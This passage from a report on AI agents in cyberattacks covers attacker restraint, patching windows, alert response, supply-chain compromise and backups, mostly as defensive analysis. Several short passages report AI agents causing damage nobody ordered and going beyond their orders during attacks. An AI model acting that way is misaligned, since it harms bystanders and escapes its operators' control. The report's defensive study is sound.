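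| Predatory Sparrow, June 2025 | None known | A bank and a cryptocurrency exchange | Bank customers lost access to accounts |
| Poland, December 2025 | No self-spreading code | Power and heating sites | No loss of heat or electricity |
| Stryker, March 2026 | Erased only devices the company managed | A medical-device maker | Late deliveries and rescheduled operations |

The Polish attack did the least harm to the public, mostly because the EDR software worked and the smaller plant's staff reacted quickly, so the limited harm shouldn't count as restraint. Judged by what the attackers tried to do and the precautions they took, Stuxnet was the most restrained of these operations. Predatory Sparrow's peacetime attacks come next if its claims are true, but its wartime attacks look much more like Handala's. "Lower restraint" fairly describes the Polish and Stryker attacks, and it would also fit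 the attack on Nobitex.

### Maschmeyer's trade-off

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that careful operations are rare partly because they are hard to carry out. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (*International Security*, 2021), Maschmeyer says that attackers want speed, intensity (how much damage is done) and control over the effects of a covert cyber operation, but improving one tends to make the other two worse.

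Attackers have to work secretly inside systems that somebody else designed and runs. Learning how an unfamiliar system behaves takes time, so attackers who hurry are more likely to make mistakes. More damaging attacks usually involve larger or more sensitive systems, which take longer to understand and may react unexpectedly. Attackers can also lose control at any moment if the victim discovers them and removes them.

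Maschmeyer tested this on Russia's attacks on Ukraine. In December 2015, after many months of preparation, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers for no more than six hours. A year later, a more automated attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The industrial security researcher Joe Slowik concluded that the hackers had meant to cause lasting physical damage and had failed because of errors in their code. NotPetya was far more destructive, but its makers lost control of it.

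The Polish attack fits the argument. The attackers had only eleven days at the smaller heating plant and caused a short stoppage. They had months at the larger one, but the EDR software cut off their control at the last moment.

The Stryker attack fits Maschmeyer's argument less well. The attackers erased tens of thousands of devices in three hours, and the damage stayed inside the company's own systems. They didn't have to learn how those systems behaved, because Stryker already had a tool that could reliably erase any of its devices. Maschmeyer could reply that nobody has published how long the attackers spent preparing, and that Stryker recovered in about a month without any visible effect on the war. Even so, a company that manages all its devices from one place may let attackers combine speed, intensity and control.

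### Would AI ease the trade-off?

AI should let attackers understand unfamiliar systems faster. In Maschmeyer's argument, this is the work that depends most on skilled labour. The Polish attackers made mistakes that an AI agent might have corrected. They tried to reach some motor controllers through the wrong network port, and their script stopped too early at some of the farms. After the EDR software blocked DynoWiper, the attackers produced the next two versions 53 minutes apart, judging by the dates in the files. The agent in the JadePuffer ransomware case corrected one of its failures in 31 seconds, though that was probably an easier problem.

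Industrial systems are also becoming less of an obstacle to AI agents. Claude Mythos Preview has sometimes completed AISI's Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial controls. But a real heating plant is less predictable than a simulation, and an agent that has never encountered one may wrongly predict what happens when a turbine stops.

Attackers need control over an attack both to make it work and to keep it from harming anyone but the target. AI will probably help with the first, but it will help with the second only if the attackers ask for it. A careful state could have an AI agent check what each machine does and spare any that a hospital depends on. Handala's operators could have done the same, but there is no sign that they would have wanted to.

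Agents can also do damage that nobody ordered, such as the data loss in the card-theft campaign Sela reconstructed and the outages the NCSC has seen. A state that gives agents to hired criminals will know especially little about what they are doing. AI will therefore probably make destructive attacks faster and more damaging before it makes them more precise, at least for attackers who care little about precision.

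Three kinds of evidence would help settle the question:

- **Preparation time.** If attackers start causing long blackouts after days of preparation instead of months, AI has probably eased the trade-off between speed and intensity. Investigators would have to show that AI did the work, since the smaller Polish plant fell in eleven days without any known help from it.
- **The attackers' own records.** Transcripts like those on Vapor Panda's server, but from a destructive attack, would show how often agents went beyond their orders.
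- **Tests with forbidden targets.** A simulated network could include a clinic's systems that the agent has instructions to leave alone. Testers could then count how often it damages them, with and without a time limit.

The number of bystanders harmed per attack is a more useful measure than the total, which could rise just because there are more attacks. If harm per attack stays level while attacks become faster and more destructive, AI has eased Maschmeyer's trade-off. If it rises instead, attackers are still losing control as they gain speed and intensity.

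## Which company defences are most exposed

Companies use much the same defences against spies, thieves and saboteurs, and rarely know in advance which of them will attack. Some of these defences work however fast or numerous the attackers are. Others have worked mainly because skilled attackers were few, took days over each victim and ignored companies that weren't worth the effort. AI agents weaken this second group by making attackers faster, more numerous and less selective.

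The ranking below puts the most exposed defences first. It is a judgement based on the cases, and the middle places could easily swap.

| Rank | Defence | Works best when attackers are | What holds up better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monthly patching of internet-facing systems | Slow and few | Fixes within hours, and fewer exposed systems |
| 2 | Alerts that wait for a person | Slow | Software that isolates a machine by itself |
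| 3 | Old or industrial equipment that nobody checks | Few and selective | Taking it off the internet |
| 4 | Trust in suppliers | Selective | Narrow access for each supplier |
| 5 | Passwords and login procedures | Few and selective | Passkeys, and strict checks on resets |
| 6 | Separation of networks | Slow, to some extent | Separation combined with monitoring |
| 7 | Backups | Almost anything | An offline copy that staff have practised restoring |

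### How long companies have to install a fix

A company is safe from a flaw if it installs the fix before anyone attacks that flaw. Its exposure therefore depends on whether its time-to-patch, the interval before it installs the fix, is shorter than the time-to-exploit. Published figures for both vary widely.

Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, measures the time from the release of a fix to the first observed attack. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) collects its yearly figures, which fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023 and an estimated minus 7 (a week before the fix) in 2025. The security company Rapid7 measures from public disclosure instead, according to Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). The consultant Carl Heaton based a third measure on CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws in *The vulnerability that gets you is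 nine months old* (2026).

Verizon's annual breach report reportedly gives a median patching time of 43 days. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports longer medians from the credit-rating company Moody's.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Average time from fix to first observed attack, 2025 | Minus 7 days |
| Rapid7 | Average time from disclosure to attack, serious flaws, third quarter of 2026 | 3 days |
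| Heaton | Median time from publication to confirmed exploitation | 272 days |
| Verizon | Median time to patch | 43 days |
| Moody's | Median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit | 87 days |
| Moody's | Median time to patch other flaws | 107 days |

Patching can still prevent attacks even though Mandiant's average is negative, because that average includes zero-days. If half of all exploited flaws were first attacked 30 days before the fix and the other half 16 days after it, the average would be minus seven days. A company that always patched within two weeks would still avoid half the attacks.

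Rapid7 also found that 71 per cent of the exploitation it tracked began within a week of disclosure. That is hard to reconcile with an average of three days unless nearly all of those early attacks came within about a day, so the "average" may be a median.

Heaton's median is so much longer mostly because it measures the time until CISA listed a flaw, which can be long after the first attack, and because CISA added many old flaws when it began the catalogue in November 2021. But it also suggests that neglected systems remain exposed to old flaws. CISA listed nearly 47 per cent of the 1,656 flaws more than a year after publication, and about 13 per cent on the day of publication or earlier.

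Many websites misreport these numbers. FoxxeLabs' *From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* credits Mandiant's 2026 report with a median of 10 hours, while Claw Times credits the same report with 44 days, down from more than 700 in 2020. In Mandiant's series, 44 days is the figure for 2020.

The patching figures have problems too. A median that covers only completed fixes will be shorter than one that also counts machines still waiting for a patch, which may partly explain why Verizon's figure is half of Moody's. Moody's data is from February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and the record updates that followed.

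Not every flaw leaves companies open to attack for 40 days, the difference between 43 days and three. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group compared flaws disclosed since January 2025 with those that attackers used. In 2026 Google saw attacks on only 0.23 per cent of newly disclosed flaws, or about one in 431 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*).

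That share is low partly because skilled attackers have been scarce and had to decide which flaws were worth writing an exploit for. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, about 11 a month. The monthly rate roughly quadrupled for flaws Google rates as high risk. Google thinks most of the growth comes from flaws that already had fixes, the kind that exploit_agent attacked.

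#### A company with 1,000 exposed systems

Suppose a company has 1,000 systems that attackers can reach from the internet, all running a program with a flaw for which a patch has just been released. A working exploit appears on day 2. The company takes a median of 43 days to patch a system, so it has fixed 500 of them by day 43.

The number of systems still unpatched on day 2 depends on how patching proceeds. The simplest assumption is that every unpatched system has the same chance of being patched each day. If 1,000 systems are unpatched at the start, the number still unpatched after *t* days is then 1,000 × 0.5^(*t*/*m*), where *m* is the median time to patch in days.

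| Days after the fix | Still open, 43-day median | Still open, 5-day median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 968 | 758 |
| 7 | 893 | 379 |
| 14 | 798 | 144 |
| 30 | 617 | 16 |

Cutting the median from 43 days to 5 is a large improvement, but it makes little difference on the day the exploit appears, when even the faster schedule leaves three-quarters of the systems open. If staff instead patched the systems at a steady pace, 977 would be open that day under the slow schedule and 800 under the fast one. If the company tested the fix for a few days and then installed it everywhere at once, all 1,000 would be open on day 2.

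The faster schedule helps much more after day 2. From then on, it cuts the total time that systems stay open by 91 per cent, from about 60,000 system-days with the 43-day median to 5,500 with the 5-day one. If, for illustration, an open system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in each day, the slow company would expect about six break-ins and the fast one about 0.55, which still means a 42 per cent chance of at least one. A single break-in may be enough if it lets the attacker reach the rest of the network.

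To fix 90 per cent of the systems by day 2, the company would need a median patching time of about 14 hours. The British agency's advice to patch internet-facing systems within hours follows fairly directly from an exploit arriving in two days, though it looks extreme compared with normal practice.

Few companies can patch 1,000 systems that fast, so it matters which ones they patch first and how many they expose at all. Of the 43 serious flaws that Rapid7 saw attackers start exploiting in the third quarter of 2026, 34 needed neither a login nor a mistake by a user. A company can patch flaws like these first and leave a hard-to-exploit bug in an internal accounts program until the weekend.

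New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, advises companies to find out which of their systems can be reached from the internet and to disconnect as many as possible, especially administrators' login pages. KBY Technologies reports that the agency's British counterpart suggests putting many of these systems behind a VPN, a gateway that checks who is connecting. But the gateway itself can still be reached from the internet. Attackers got into the Polish wind and solar farms through such devices, and Greig (2026) reports that 14 per cent of the flaws exploited between January and August were in edge and security appliances, the equipment at the boundary of a company's network.

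Patching will probably get harder before it gets easier. Software makers disclosed 10,740 flaws in August, twice as many as in January. Google's team of flaw-hunters will cut the time it gives software makers before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 60 in February 2027, and to 30 in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Shorter deadlines should get fixes out sooner, but somebody at each company still has to install them.

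### Alerts at two in the morning

Detection is less exposed than patching because today's agents are so noisy. The problem is responding to an alert in time. The times below show how long a defender might have, but they can't be ranked against each other because they measure different stages of an attack.

| Case | What happened in that time | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya at Merck, 2017 | Infected about 10,000 machines | 90 seconds |
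| DIVD, 2026 | First access to complete control of a machine | 12 minutes |
| Criminal intrusions in 2025, CrowdStrike's average | First compromised machine to another one | 29 minutes |
| Some Artex intrusions, 2026 | First targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest test network | Median run to full success | 15.4 hours |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | First login to ransomware | 9 days |

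Suppose the furniture wholesaler pays an outside firm to watch its alerts at night. An alert goes off at 2 a.m. The analyst needs ten minutes to decide it is serious and ten more to wake the wholesaler's IT manager. The manager takes ten minutes to log in, twenty to understand the situation and five to disconnect the affected machine. These fairly generous guesses add up to 55 minutes. An attacker moving at CrowdStrike's average speed would have reached a second machine 26 minutes earlier.

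That is bad but recoverable. The manager would probably still get there before an Artex user gained an administrator's powers, which would take three hours. But nobody is actually watching at the wholesaler, so the attacker would have until staff arrived at eight, enough time to complete the same attack twice.

Software can be much quicker if the company lets it act without human approval. EDR software can isolate a laptop within moments of an alert, and at the larger Polish heating plant it blocked the wiper on its own. If the alert is false, one salesperson can't work until morning. Disconnecting the server that runs the web shop over a false alarm loses sales, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the software may do that.

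At Binance the alert worked, but nobody had planned how to cut off the hackers' access. The wholesaler can avoid that mistake without a night shift, but it needs a short written list of what the monitoring firm may switch off at 2 a.m. without calling anybody.

The noise may not last either, since attackers can tell their agents to be quieter, as one of Aur0ra's operators did. A company that detects attackers by their thousands of failed logins would then get much less warning.

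### Equipment that nobody was looking at

Old systems often stay safe because nobody has bothered to attack them. A supplier page from 2014 may have many vulnerabilities, but a person used to have to find it, work out what it was and decide it was worth the time. The NCSC says an AI agent can find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that "might once have gone unnoticed for years".

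This defence loses most if attackers stop being selective, because it only works while they choose other targets. It ranks below patching and alerts only because fewer companies rely on it entirely. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap", and Martin reports that Horne meant companies that keep unsupported systems running and put off upgrades to save money. The agency advises companies to plan to replace or remove any internet-facing system they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in.

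Removing such a system is harder in a factory than taking down a web page. Industrial controllers can run for decades, and a plant may have to stop production to update one. Some no longer receive updates. But the attackers in the Polish case mostly didn't need a new flaw, because many of the devices still had their default passwords. Changing those passwords requires a site visit, and keeping a controller off any network that outsiders can reach protects it even if its software is never updated.

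The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. AI agents are still less proven against industrial equipment than against office computers. That may not protect plants much, because a plant can also stop when the office computers that handle its orders and deliveries stop working.

### Suppliers, and what a shutdown costs them

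That is roughly what happened at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). At the end of August 2025 attackers got into the British carmaker's systems, which JLR then shut down to contain the damage. Its factories built no cars for about five weeks and began a phased restart on 8 October. A group using the name of the three-group alliance claimed the attack. Nobody has shown that AI played a part.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK economy between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion, with a central estimate of £1.9 billion, and affected more than 5,000 organisations. JLR reported £196 million of exceptional costs from the attack in the quarter to September, which doesn't include the profit it lost on cars it couldn't build.

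The Centre thought more than half of the cost fell on JLR. That leaves less than £950 million for everyone else, or under £190,000 each on average. A big logistics company can absorb a loss of that size. For a forty-person firm that makes one part for one customer, it could be a year's profit, and the firm can't fix the problem because the fault is in JLR's computers. The government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to help JLR support its suppliers.

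A ransomware gang that estimates a victim's losses from its revenue will miss most of the losses to other organisations, and so will the victim when it decides how much to spend on security. Jaguar Land Rover, for example, had reason to weigh its own losses but less reason, or none, to weigh those of 5,000 other organisations.

Attackers can also get in through a supplier, as they did through ConnectWise in October. The supplier's customers depend on attackers not noticing the connection, or not thinking it worth using. Relying on this is becoming less safe because Artex can map which organisations trust each other and attack the weakest. Giving each supplier access only to the system it looks after, and only while it is working on it, still helps.

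#### TeamPCP and the software underneath

A company's suppliers include the makers of the free software it uses. In March 2026 TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a free tool that developers use to check their software for flaws. Developers' automated systems ran the altered version, which stole the credentials it found. One victim was LiteLLM, a free program that companies use to connect their own software to many AI models. The criminals then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed available for a few hours.

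LiteLLM was a good target because a company that uses it may store the keys to all its AI services in one place. Mercor, an AI training startup, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Its stolen data later helped outsiders find Claude Mythos Preview.

The wholesaler could have this problem without knowing it. If the developer of its web shop added a chatbot last year, the chatbot may depend on LiteLLM or something similar without any record of it. Such software also has many ordinary flaws. Google tracked 2,076 in AI-related programs between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed this year. Markovic reports that half of this year's were in frameworks for coordinating AI agents. Another 212 were in the group of programs that includes LiteLLM, and nearly a quarter of those came from two kinds of mistake, one of which was leaving a connection open without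 a login.

TeamPCP's attack also complicates the advice to patch within hours. Companies that installed the newest LiteLLM immediately got the malware, while those that waited a few days avoided it. NotPetya's first victims had likewise installed a routine update to their accounting software. A sensible compromise is to rush fixes for internet-facing systems but wait a few days before installing new versions of developers' components, unless they fix a flaw that attackers are already using.

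### Passwords and the people who reset them

Stolen passwords were already cheap before AI. Now an agent can try each one everywhere it might work, so a thief can check tens of thousands of them without hiring anyone to do the repetitive work. A reused password can therefore expose a company that no attacker has taken an interest in, which was less likely before.

A second login step stops most attacks that use stolen passwords. Neither Colonial Pipeline's old remote-access account nor Change Healthcare's portal had one. But the criminals Google caught in May had a way around it in one popular tool, and people can be tricked into typing their codes into a fake page.

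Passkeys protect against fake login pages, however many an AI model can write. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on the user's device and works only with the genuine website, so the user has no code to read out to an attacker or type into a fake page. The NCSC recommends passkeys wherever possible and other forms of two-step login elsewhere, above all for administrators and remote access.

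Attackers may then target the help desks that replace lost passkeys. In April 2025, an attacker got into the retailer Marks & Spencer's systems through what its chairman told MPs was a sophisticated impersonation involving an outside supplier. The company expected the attack to reduce its profit by about £300 million. Cheap voice imitation will make it easier to impersonate employees in large numbers of calls, so a help desk shouldn't reset an account just because the caller sounds like the finance director. It can call back on a number already on file, which works however good the imitation is.

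Programs have logins too, and these get less attention than people's. An access key for a cloud service usually requires no second login step, may never expire and often sits in a file that several people can read. GTG-1002, the ShinyHunters affiliates and TeamPCP all used keys like this. A company has to find its keys before it can replace them regularly and limit what each can do.

### Barriers and backups

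Separating a network into parts helps against fast and slow attackers alike, because even a fast AI agent can't use a connection that doesn't exist. If the wholesaler's print server can't connect to the machine that controls everyone's logins, a flaw in the printing software doesn't give an attacker control of the whole company's systems.

In practice, companies nearly always forget a few connections. At the smaller Polish heating plant, a mistake on a private mobile network let the attackers reach a controller from a wind farm. Agents are good at finding such mistakes because they check everything and don't tire. GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest test network in every run, but it took a median of 15.4 hours, much longer than the 90 seconds at Merck. Barriers give the people and software monitoring the network time to act. Without that monitoring, they may only delay the attack by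 hours.

Of a company's defences, backups depend least on what attackers are like. A copy on a disconnected disk is safe from an agent of any ability. A copy on the network is more exposed because attackers look for backups early. Last spring's hacktivist altered one so that restoring it would have brought the infection back. Keeping several older copies helps against such tampering.

Recovery also takes longer than people expect. If the wholesaler has 20 terabytes of files and its network carries one gigabit per second, copying them back takes at least 44 hours once staff have clean machines to copy them to. Stryker needed about a month to restore its operations. A company that has practised recovery at least knows whether it will take two days or four weeks, and can decide what to restore first.

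None of this prevents thieves from publishing what they stole. The only reliable protection against that is not to hold the data, so deleting the records of customers who have not bought anything for years improves security as well as legal compliance.

### If many companies fall at once

The discussion above considers one company at a time, but how quickly the capability spreads also matters, because companies attacked at the same time need the same people and money to recover.

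Suppose 100 specialist teams serve a region, and each serious intrusion keeps a team busy for two weeks. If 400 companies need help over a year, about eight call each week and none of them waits. If the same 400 call on one day, the first 100 get a team at once and the last 100 wait six weeks. The PaperCut attacker breached almost as many organisations, 395, in one campaign, though most of them probably didn't need two weeks of expert help.

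Insurers have a similar problem. They can cover expensive losses as long as most customers don't have them at the same time. That is a reasonable assumption for fires, but a much weaker one for companies that all run the same software. If attacks rise gradually, an insurer can raise prices and demand better security at the next renewal, but if they rise suddenly, it has to pay claims on policies it priced for fewer attacks, or argue that an exclusion for state-backed attacks applies. The government would also find it harder to guarantee loans for thirty companies in the same month than for one carmaker.

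Shared suppliers would make both problems worse. The local firm that looks after the wholesaler's computers might have eighty other customers and four technicians. If an attacker used the firm's tools to reach every customer, all eighty-one companies would need help from those technicians at the same time.

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four to seven months, but each release spreads a capability suddenly, because anyone can then download what only a few companies' customers had before. Attackers then need some time to build it into their tools. Artex went public in August, attackers were using it within weeks, and by November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. A fair guess is therefore that companies have roughly one to three months after a capable open model comes out. If a model's weights were stolen, they could have the same amount of time but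 no warning. Both kinds of spread would be slower than WannaCry, which took a day, but would take much less time than a normal budget cycle.

### The case for the defenders

There is a serious argument that this will turn out well, because defenders can use the same models and can use them before attackers do. Project Glasswing was the best-known attempt, but governments are also doing this. The British government planned a four-week trial, Project DROMOS, in which AI looked for weaknesses in the government's own networks. Martin reports that officials then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. The NCSC is also getting £70 million for a centre that will search for flaws across the country's infrastructure and economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents meant to detect and block attacks inside organisations.

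AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, describes using AI to make systems harder to break into, to detect and investigate threats, and to automate the response. Defenders also have advantages that don't depend on AI. The NCSC points out that they own the systems and can put sensors in them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. An attacker has to discover all of that.

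The record so far partly supports this view. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Pogorelec that boards often confuse the explosion in finding flaws with an explosion in exploiting them, which "hasn't materialized". Only 8 per cent of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter involved operational use of AI. Ordinary precautions have also stopped real attacks. Login controls stopped the autonomous half of the DeepSeek attacker's campaign, and Binance blocked 57 North Korean attempts before it failed to block one. The NCSC says best practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

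But Beek's figure covers the months up to September, and the rise in Britain came mostly afterwards. It is also a share of published reports, so it leaves out attacks in which nobody noticed the AI.

Companies can still be attacked through flaws that defenders find first, because disclosing a flaw shows attackers where to look. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and BeyondTrust fixed it. Google then saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Google says this is largely because researchers point their agents at the most sensitive software.

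#### Why defence is harder to automate

Chismon describes a difficulty with using AI agents for defence in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. An attacker's agent can detect when it has succeeded, because the exploit works or the malware makes contact. A defender's agent often has no such signal. If nothing happens after it changes a firewall rule, the rule may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack.

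Mistakes also have much more serious consequences for defenders than for attackers. An attacker who fails can usually try again. A defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off every remote employee. Martin relays Chismon's point that some directors would hardly care whether an attacker or a clumsy defender had brought down their IT, though the defender is the only one they could confront about it.

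Much of the work isn't technical. An AI product can write a fix, but it can't get anyone to agree to install it. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists the agency's examples of non-technical work, such as getting a budget to replace an old server, finding a time to patch, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break.

Chismon suggests automating low-risk jobs first and judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. At the wholesaler, isolating one laptop does well on all five, because it affects one person and takes a minute to undo. Resetting every password at once affects everybody and may lock out the only person who could reverse it. A small company can sort its possible actions this way in an afternoon, which would close some of the gap between 55 minutes and 29.

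The defenders' case is probably right about the long run for widely used software, which has well-funded makers and a finite number of serious flaws. It is much weaker for the next year or two at companies that install fixes late. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* says the coming fixes will address "decades of technical debt", but each company has to install them itself, and attackers can see which flaws they correct.

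### Which firms are worst placed

Moody's thinks organisations with weak patching face the greatest credit risk, particularly if they have large networks with many places to attack. It adds that small and mid-sized companies could become worthwhile targets as attacks get cheaper.

Of the two groups, the mid-sized companies look worse off. A large company with a poor patching record usually has a security team, some money and a responsive supplier. A very small one may run almost entirely on cloud services, so Microsoft or Google does the patching and the owner mainly has to protect a few logins. Mid-sized firms like the wholesaler have enough of their own servers to be vulnerable and too few staff to look after them.

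Within that group, the most exposed organisations have an outdated system facing the internet, nobody monitoring their network at night, and backups on the same network as everything else. Those whose customers or patients can't wait for them to recover are even more exposed, because they are more likely to pay a ransom. Manufacturers, schools and hospitals often fit most of this description, as do the local IT firms that many of them share.

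A company may also be exposed if most of its income comes from one customer that could stop ordering for five weeks. It can't patch that customer's servers, but it can hold more cash, look for a second customer, or check whether its insurance covers an attack on another company. Many of JLR's suppliers presumably hadn't taken these precautions.

A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will come from whatever people can still do better, including niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and the use of insiders. For companies that have fixed their software and logins, the biggest remaining weakness may then be a remote employee they have never met, or an equipment controller that is kept in a locked room and has no surviving manual.
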